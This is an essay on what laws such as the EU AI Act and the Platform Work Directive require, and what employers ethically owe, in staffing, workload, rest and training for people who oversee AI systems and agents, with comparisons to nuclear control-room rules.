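The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it and employs the overseer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

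- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 is stronger than control room rules on the power to intervene. It mentions automation bias but not fatigue or workload, and a stop button is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles on overseeing automated systems, cites a finding that drivers of automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over.

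Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The two can include the person operating the system, according to the recital as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems, where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. The minimum applies to each match, not each shift, so the same two people could lawfully verify a thousand matches a day.

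The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's own duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. "Support" could cover staffing. Gaube and colleagues count available time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and a court might agree that a reviewer with 23 seconds per case lacks support. But the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so an employer could argue that the size of the team is its own decision.

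A staffing number can also become binding through the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures and which deployers must follow. If the maker of a hiring system specified that one person should check no more than 60 applications a day, an employer with 600 applications a day would need ten reviewers, unless it successfully invoked its freedom to organise its own resources. Few makers will volunteer such a figure, since it makes their product look more expensive than a competitor's, and the AI Act doesn't require them to. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the computing power and hardware that a system needs, but not the number of people needed to oversee it.

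Article 4 covers a much wider group, including the insurance company, because it applies to AI of every risk level. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures that support its development, and they needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers were worried about the burden on small firms, which is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. But for a person who approves payments all day, one introductory course might be enough even if the reviewer learned little from it, whereas a reactor operator has to pass an exam.

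### Dates and exemptions

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't bind anyone yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted it the following July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their stated reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
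|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of systems on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for AI in some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

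Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the oversight duties, because the duties don't apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date unless somebody significantly changes its design. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. An employer could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027 and still have no duties to its overseers under Article 26 in 2032, provided the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. AI products change quickly, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives companies a reason to describe an update as minor.

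### Guidance and draft standards

Guidance could still give "support" a more definite meaning. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26 as well as Article 14. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft the Commission published in May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will come later. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists one other draft, on reporting serious incidents, in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

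A company that follows an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May, three of the standards for the AI Act were open for public comment and most of the others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in August, and comments closed on 7 October. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A standard for every sector can hardly set crew sizes, but it could reasonably include a method for working out how many cases one person can check, which would help employers more.

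The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also have a draft guide to human oversight for organisations of all types (ISO/IEC, 2025). They say a second project, at an earlier stage, would set requirements for how organisations put human-machine teaming into practice. Rules on staffing and workload would fit more naturally in the second project, though companies only have to follow international standards if a law or contract requires it.

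### Enough people to oversee platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to imposing a staffing duty. It covers companies that assign jobs such as deliveries or taxi rides through an app and often use software to set pay, rate workers or close their accounts. Under Article 10, these companies must have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the effects of automated decisions on individual workers. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the company may not dismiss or punish them for overriding one. The AI Act does not give this protection to an insurance reviewer who holds up too many payments.

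Only a person may decide to suspend a worker or close their account. The company must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds that the decisions have violated workers' rights, it must act, and stop using the system if appropriate.

The directive doesn't define "sufficient", but an inspector could work it out case by case. Suppose a platform's software proposes 500 courier suspensions a month and a fair review takes 30 minutes, which makes 250 hours of work. A reviewer who checks cases for 4.2 hours a shift, 4.5 shifts a week, provides about 82 hours a month, so the platform needs about three reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each case.

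A directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't rely on it against a private company until national law includes it. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to make that change. In mid-August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. In May the German government was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to how the law should classify workers. If so, the staffing duty may reach national law with little discussion of what it means.

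### Counting content moderators

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies on public reporting instead. When a user appeals against the removal of a post or an account, appropriately qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision, which can't be left to software alone. Every six months, the largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, and what qualifications, training and support those people have.

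The reports soon made it possible to compare platforms. In November 2023 Reuters quoted a Commission official as saying that X had 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. The comparison is rough, because the counts include English speakers who may also handle posts from outside the EU, and because the platforms differ in size. X's next report listed almost 20 percent fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11, and in May 2024 the Commission demanded an explanation. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading account verification.

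Platforms don't have to employ a particular number of staff, but publishing their staff numbers allowed the regulator to ask about a fall. Headcount is not very informative without the number of cases, so a useful disclosure rule for AI overseers would require employers to report both.

### Working time and the duty of safety

General labour law applies to AI overseers as it does to other workers. The EU's Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours, normally calculated over up to four months, and requires 11 hours of rest a day and a further 24 hours once a week. An employer could therefore schedule six 13-hour days followed by 35 hours off, a week of 78 hours less meal breaks, and compensate with shorter weeks later. The American nuclear rule allows a higher average but caps any one week at 72 hours, so it is stricter about the long weeks in which a tired person is most likely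 to miss something.

One European limit does depend on how demanding the work is. Night workers whose jobs involve special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain may not work more than eight hours in any 24-hour period that includes night work. National law or collective agreements decide which jobs qualify. Someone who reviews escalations at 3 a.m. would have a fair claim to be covered. A 1990 European directive also requires employers to interrupt screen work periodically with breaks or changes of activity, though it doesn't set their length.

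Employers in the EU must also ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work, which includes trying to relieve monotony. These duties can incidentally improve oversight. For example, an employer must act if a queue is so long that it makes reviewers ill. But if a reviewer approves a forged letter every week without coming to harm herself, the employer has met its duty to her. The limits are the same however much damage a mistake could do.

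Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must also protect people outside their workforce from risks to health or safety, as far as is reasonably practicable. This could cover a pedestrian whose safety depends on a tired remote driver, but not a customer who loses money. American federal law is narrower. Its general safety duty protects employees from hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and it requires extra pay for most employees after 40 hours a week but doesn't cap adults' hours.

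### Rights to a human review

Several other laws require a person to review certain automated decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for human intervention when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. European regulators' guidance says that token involvement isn't enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test of whether human involvement was meaningful. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when its federal government uses automation for high-impact decisions.

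Two California rules affect people who oversee AI. Under privacy regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027 when they automate significant decisions, a person counts as involved only if they understand the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Since 2025, state law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary; a doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision.

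None of these laws sets a staffing level or a minimum time per case. Health insurance shows why that matters. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to help deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, qualified people with full authority signed every denial without meaningfully reviewing it. Requiring reviewers to analyse each case would help, because a court could conclude that nobody can do so in a second, though it would be harder to conclude that about 30 seconds.

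### Compared with a licensed control room

A US nuclear reactor may not run with less than its minimum crew. The closest equivalents for AI are rules requiring two people for each biometric match and "sufficient" staff at a platform. Neither sets how many people an employer must have on duty at a given time.

Nuclear regulators also approve staffing before a plant operates, and at new plants that includes the company's own staffing plan. Under the AI Act, public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. They must send the results to a regulator, but the regulator doesn't have to approve them. The EU's AI Office is responsible for a template questionnaire for these assessments, and it could easily include questions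 about how many reviewers there will be and how many cases each will handle.

The AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, but a lack of staff doesn't clearly trigger this duty. If eight of a company's ten reviewers resign, the system and its instructions stay the same. The company may be breaching its duty to support the other two, for which it could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the system can keep running.

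The US government has a stricter rule for its own agencies. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, an agency must test and assess "high-impact" AI before using it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. This is a much easier standard to meet than the one for nuclear work-hour waivers, which managers may grant only for safety or security.

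| Rule | Number of people | Load per person | Rest | Competence | Staffing approved before use | Must stop if staff run short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Two per match for some biometric systems | No limit | No limit | Necessary competence and training | No | Not clearly |
| Platform Work Directive | "Sufficient" | No limit | No limit | Necessary competence and training | No | No |
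| Digital Services Act | Largest platforms publish numbers | No limit | No limit | Qualified staff for appeals | No | No |
| EU working-time and safety law | None | Only to protect the worker's health | 11 hours a day, 48-hour average week | Safety training | No | No |
| US memorandum on federal agencies' AI | None | No limit | No limit | Training for operators | Agency's own assessment | Possibly, unless waived |
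| Existing US reactors | Fixed minimum per shift | No limit | 10 hours between shifts, plus weekly and longer-term limits | Personal licence and regular tests | Yes | Yes |

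## Whether employers owe AI overseers comparable guarantees

An employer can owe its staff something that no law requires. The case for saying that it owes AI overseers the same kinds of guarantee as control room staff runs as follows:

1. An employer assigns a person to catch an AI system's errors and makes that person answerable for the ones that get through.
2. The person can catch errors reliably only with enough time, rest and skill.
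3. The employer controls all three, through the length of the queue, the size of the team, the schedule and the training.
4. So the employer must provide them.

The evidence supports the first three steps fairly well, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Volunteers who spent longer on each request and saw more of the facts approved fewer unsafe ones, and people who are short of sleep miss more. The evidence that overseers lose their skills is weaker, since the two endoscopy studies have conflicting results. The third step needs a small correction, because an employer can give people ten hours off but can't make them sleep.

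### An excuse for the overseer

The maxim "ought implies can" is the obvious way to connect them. Bradley (2024) discusses an argument for the maxim that starts from the intuition that people have an excuse for not doing what they were unable to do. Suppose the insurance reviewer approves 200 payments in a shift, and one goes to a forger. At three minutes a check and 4.2 hours of checking time, she could have examined only 84 payments properly.

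She could have examined the forged payment, as her manager might reply, but the same is true of any other payment in the queue. *Reasons and Abilities*, a paper on the maxim, notes that "can" might mean what a person is able to do as things stand, what they could do if their will were stronger, or what is humanly possible. The paper doesn't discuss overseers, but she couldn't have examined all 200 payments in any of these senses. If she had picked 84 at random, she would have had a 42 percent chance of including the forged one, so blaming her for missing it comes close to blaming her for bad luck.

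So the reviewer has an excuse for missing a forgery, but the excuse alone doesn't oblige the company to change her workload. The company could accept it, promise never to discipline her for a missed forgery, and keep sending her 200 payments a day. *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?* (2004) notes that philosophers usually find the arguments for the maxim good enough only for a fairly weak version, which doesn't support the conclusions people want to draw from it. Here, getting from "she isn't to blame" to "the company must hire more reviewers" takes another premise.

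Tiredness also doesn't excuse a reviewer who caused it herself, for example by spending her ten hours off at a party.

### Why the employer owes more than forgiveness

One possible missing premise is that the employer created the role. When the company names someone as the reviewer, other people rely on her. Engineers give the agents wider permissions, managers stop looking at individual payments, and customers assume somebody has read their file. If the company knows she can't do what they expect, it is misleading them and setting her up to fail. An employer that creates such a post should make sure someone can do the job.

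Profit is another possible explanation of why employers owe anything, though a poor one. It seems fair that a company that saves money by having agents settle claims should spend some of the saving on proper checking. But a public hospital with the same queue makes no profit, and it surely owes its reviewers and patients the same. Profit does help to settle how much an employer can afford.

The last candidate is that the company owes safety to the people its system affects. The company has this duty before it appoints a reviewer and keeps it afterwards. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, gives the example of a company's principal accountant, who is responsible for a tax return that an assistant is also authorised to file. The accountant's obligation is that the return be filed on time, whoever files it. Similarly, the insurance company can give the work of checking for forged letters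 to a reviewer or a contractor, but if the forgeries get through, it has still failed its customers.

The premises about the role and about safety are both sound. The employer has a duty to the overseer because it created the role, and a duty to everyone the system could harm because of the danger.

### Provide the conditions or stop relying on the overseer

Neither duty obliges the company to hire more reviewers, but the company can't justify relying on the reviewer as the safeguard while withholding the conditions she needs to do the job. It can provide those conditions, or it can stop relying on her and make the payments safe in some other way. For example, it might lower the amount that an agent can pay, hold the money for two days, have software compare each account number with the customer's file, or take the agents off the task.

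If a company would stop its AI agents from making payments when their human reviewer went home, it relies on her and owes her staffing, rest and training guarantees comparable to those in control rooms. If it would let the agents continue, she isn't a safeguard, and the company shouldn't discipline her for missed errors or tell customers that a person checks their payments. Part 53, the American rules for new reactors, similarly distinguishes plants whose safety depends on people from plants whose safety doesn't.

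In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three are also what make a person morally responsible. An employer that overloads a reviewer until she doesn't know what she is approving therefore loses effective oversight and can't fairly blame her for the outcome.

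According to Sterz and colleagues, exhaustion weakens an overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. Time pressure weakens knowledge and, in extreme cases, takes away the power to act, such as when an overseer has only a split second to override the system. Monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, which they also count as a loss of self-control. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

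These links come mostly from reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of them need considerable empirical research. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. An employer can learn from their account what to look for, but must test whether a queue of 84 is acceptable.

*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to a crash than participants with a choice did. This only shows how people felt, but it should worry an employer that hopes a sense of responsibility will keep its reviewers careful. The paper also suggests that knowledge and control may matter less when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance. An editor who polishes marketing copy written by an AI system doesn't need the same guarantees as control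 room staff.

### Who takes the blame

Under the halfway arrangement, somebody else takes the blame, which gives employers a reason to prefer it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest a failed automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. When the angle became extreme enough, the stall warning stopped, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the systems. The manufacturer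 knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. French investigators gave several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

Guarantees of this kind don't prevent scapegoating by themselves, since airline pilots have limits on their hours and regular checks and are still scapegoated. Operators don't always get the blame, though. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the fault, and she thinks scapegoating is most likely in the days just after a dramatic accident. Her evidence is a handful of cases, drawn mostly from American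 press coverage, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Her description fits the Tempe crash, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

Simply excusing the overseer may leave nobody to hold responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In a "culpability gap", everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody has much reason to prevent the next accident and victims are less likely to get compensation. In an "active responsibility gap", people whose job is to prevent harm don't recognise their duty or can't carry it out. The paper's example is soldiers who know the laws of war but use an AI weapon illegally, because they had too little training or couldn't resist pressure from their superiors. A reviewer with a daily target of 200 approvals faces the same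 kind of pressure.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so that for each relevant action at least one person understood the system well enough and was capable of meeting their responsibility for it. That person need not be the one at the screen. They think it fair to blame a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. By the same reasoning, a manager who sends a reviewer 200 payments, knowing that she can check only 84, is responsible for what the reviewer misses.

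For this to work, the company would have to record who set the length of the queue, how many hours the reviewer had worked and how long she had for each payment. Otherwise, when a forged letter gets through, investigators will find her click in the log but no record of the manager's decision.

### Good conditions for a bad system

Better working conditions could also do harm if they make a system that nobody should use look acceptable. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people could do the checking the policies expected. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The policies still made the systems look safe, and they moved responsibility from the leaders who chose the systems to the staff who operated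 them.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Longer breaks or a smaller caseload for the detective wouldn't have addressed the decision to use such a system. Green thinks police shouldn't use facial recognition at all and that no form of oversight could make it acceptable.

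This is a good argument against treating rest and staffing as proof of safety. Reviewers need time, rest and skill to catch errors, but these may not be enough, and an employer that provides them still has to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green proposes much the same for government agencies. An agency would test how people work with the algorithm before adopting it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff, and would keep monitoring afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case. None of the existing policies required such a test, whereas the NRC has crews rehearse emergencies before it accepts a new staffing plan.

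Much of the evidence concerns predictions that an overseer can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. An insurance reviewer, by contrast, can compare an account number with the customer's file. Green also cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It seems reasonable to doubt human oversight of predictions until tests show that it works, and to be somewhat more hopeful about oversight of facts that a reviewer can look up, though that needs testing too.

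### Objections from the nature of AI

A strong objection to copying crew sizes from nuclear plants is that a reactor runs for decades under the same physics, while a company may change its AI model every few months and use it for ten unrelated jobs. The objection doesn't apply to limits on hours, because a reviewer who has been awake for 19 hours is tired whichever model she is checking. It also doesn't apply to the NRC's method for new reactors, which starts from the tasks that people have to do in a particular plant. A company that changes its model has to repeat this analysis and the tests, and the cost of doing so is part of the cost of changing models. If it changes models too fast to test its reviewers, it has no grounds for relying on them.

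Many AI errors are also easier to undo than a meltdown. If an agent overpays a claim by $30, the company can write to the customer, and light checking is enough. But a mistake can't be reversed until someone notices it, and a forger who benefits from one won't report it. Correcting mistakes later can also shift the work onto the victims. Green makes this criticism of laws that let people ask for a human review after an automated decision, because many people don't know about the right or lack the means to use it, and the harm continues while they wait. A company that defends light checking because errors can be reversed should therefore be able to say who will notice the error, how soon, and what the customer will have lost by then.

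The objection about volume is harder to answer. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, checking each for one minute would take about 1,670 hours, which is all the time that nearly 400 reviewers have for checking. No employer will hire that many. This is a reason to stop relying on reviewers to check each action, but it doesn't justify appointing three reviewers and calling the result human oversight.

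People can still usefully check a sample of an AI's actions. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. At three minutes each, those checks take 150 hours, or about a week's work for five reviewers. If the reviewers recognise only half the errors they see, the sample has to be twice as large. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many tasks and have the system changed when something is wrong. The people who do it also need time, rest and skill. But sampling can't stop a particular bad action, so it suits only actions where the company can tolerate mistakes.

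### Objections from cost and practicality

An employer would often do more good by spending the money on safer software. In simulations, Volvo's own braking system, which Uber had switched off, avoided most versions of the Tempe collision, and Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Improving the software until it no longer needs a reviewer is one of the two legitimate options.

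Companies tend to send reviewers only the cases the software can't settle, and these are likely to take longer. Suppose a filter cuts the insurance company's daily escalations from 2,000 to 500, but each one now takes ten minutes to check instead of three. The work falls only from 100 hours to 83, so the company would need 20 reviewers a day instead of 24. A manager who expected staffing needs to fall as much as the number of cases would plan for only six reviewers, and most cases would not get a proper check.

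Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that safety frameworks and regulations already require oversight, and that developers can't rely on users' approval to correct an AI system if users prefer confident answers and tire of checking. They also argue that a better interface alone can't fix fatigue from long sessions. These are good reasons to protect overseers now, though they don't show that people will always be needed.

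Fixed rules also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The 1983 crew table would have required 13 operators for a plant that passed its tests with one. But people can relax flexible rules when staff are short, as the FAA did when it lowered its staffing target. A sensible compromise is to fix the requirements that hardly vary between jobs, such as rest between shifts, and to use tests to set the others. The plan should also expire when the company changes the model or the agents' permissions.

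The argument so far assumes an employer, but many of the people who approve an AI agent's actions are just its users. Mitchell and colleagues say that these users carry almost all the burden of oversight and have to check the agent while pursuing their own goal. If the user is an employee, the employer still sets the deadline and decides how many agents they run, so it owes them comparable guarantees. It should also consider that someone who wants the work finished is a poor judge of whether to stop it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who is supposed to check an AI system for unfairness and also has to invite the best candidates.

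Private users have no employer, and a software company can't put them on a rota. But a developer that counts on their approvals as a safeguard has the same choice as the insurance company. It can ask for fewer decisions and present each one better, or it can rely on another safeguard. Anthropic chose the second option when it replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automatic check.

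"Ought implies can" doesn't excuse small firms that say they can't comply, as it does the reviewer, because even the smallest firm can leave an AI system switched off. A firm that takes on more agents than it can oversee has also created its own difficulty, like the reviewer who went to the party. The burden is smaller than it sounds, since a broker with 20 escalations a day needs about an hour of one rested person's time. Small firms can't afford round-the-clock cover, which takes about five people per post, but they can let the payments wait until morning.

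### Which guarantees carry over

The four guarantees differ in how well they survive these objections.

| Guarantee | Carries over as it stands | Carries over as a method | Doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough people | A rule that the system stops or slows when the team is too small | A staffing plan that the employer tests on real reviewers | A fixed table of crew sizes; a constant watch where actions can wait |
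| Bounded load | Cutting the flow of work when it exceeds what the staff can handle | A cap based on how long a proper check takes | A controller's 70 percent limit, except as a first guess |
| Rest | A minimum break between shifts and a limit on weekly hours | Breaks during a shift, adjusted to the pace of the work | The 72-hour week that nuclear plants may use |
| Competence | A test before starting, repeated tests, and regular practice at the underlying work | The content and timing of the tests | A personal licence from a regulator; a fixed list of emergencies |

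Rest rules need the least adaptation. Ten hours off between shifts and twelve before a night shift, the upper end of what the FAA's scientific panel proposed, would be a reasonable start. Most daytime teams already work within these limits, so the cost would fall mainly on companies that run night shifts. Nobody has shown how many errors the limits prevent, but the evidence that lost sleep impairs people is much better than the evidence for any crew size. The rule should cover anyone whose approvals could lead to harm before someone else checks them. Employers should have to record their reason for each exception, as nuclear plants must.

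The company should use a test to set the number of reviewers, because the number needed depends on the system. It could run its smallest planned team at the real pace, late in a shift, with planted errors in the queue. To show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers miss no more than one error in 20, they would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row. Most companies would probably fail on the first attempt, given how many unsafe requests people approve in experiments. They could then slow the queue or rely less on the reviewers. Somebody outside the team that profits from fast payments should judge the result, and a regulator should do so where mistakes could harm people's health, liberty or livelihood.

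The limit on load matters more for AI than for reactors because a company can easily double its number of agents in an afternoon without hiring anyone, while a plant's owner can't add reactors that quickly. The cap therefore has to apply to the agents, as it does to aircraft in air traffic control, so that agents wait when the reviewers are at capacity. A cap that only measured the reviewers' workload would record the overload without preventing it.

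Employers should make sure AI overseers are competent, as they do for control room operators, but without requiring a licence, because a regulator couldn't write a useful examination for a claims reviewer whose AI agents will be running on a new model by the spring. The employer has to write the tests. Since it would also be marking its own staff's tests, as power companies do, someone outside the company should check a sample of the results.

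Overseers also need authority, which the four guarantees don't provide. The reviewer must be able to stop a payment without risking her job. Small procedural details can weaken this authority. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must report every override may let a doubtful output through because they couldn't justify overriding it. If the insurance company wants a written reason for every refusal, it should also ask for one for some approvals.

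### Duties to the overseer and duties to the public

The same guarantee can serve both the reviewer and the customer, but they have different claims on the company. The company owes the reviewer an honest account of what her job can achieve, protection from blame for failing at what the company made impossible, and work that a person can reasonably do all day. Faas and colleagues borrow a model from work psychology that describes good work as offering stimulation, mastery, agency, contact with other people and tolerable demands. Their workshop participants were happier looking at borderline cases, or using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses, than checking every answer. They also wanted to know exactly what their role and responsibilities were.

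The company owes its customers a low risk of harm, and it may reduce that risk in any way that works. It could conceivably do so by making the reviewer's job thoroughly unpleasant, testing her with planted errors all day and using software to time every decision. That might protect customers well and still treat her badly. Reviewers in a friendly office with short hours, meanwhile, may miss every forged letter.

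After a failure, the company may have to make amends to the reviewer, the customer or both. If it has excused the reviewer in advance for anything she misses at 23 seconds a payment, and a forged letter gets through, it has treated her fairly over blame but still owes the customer for failing to protect the payment. If instead the bank blocks the transfer, the customer loses nothing and has no complaint. But if the company then gives the reviewer a formal warning for approving that transfer, it owes her an apology.
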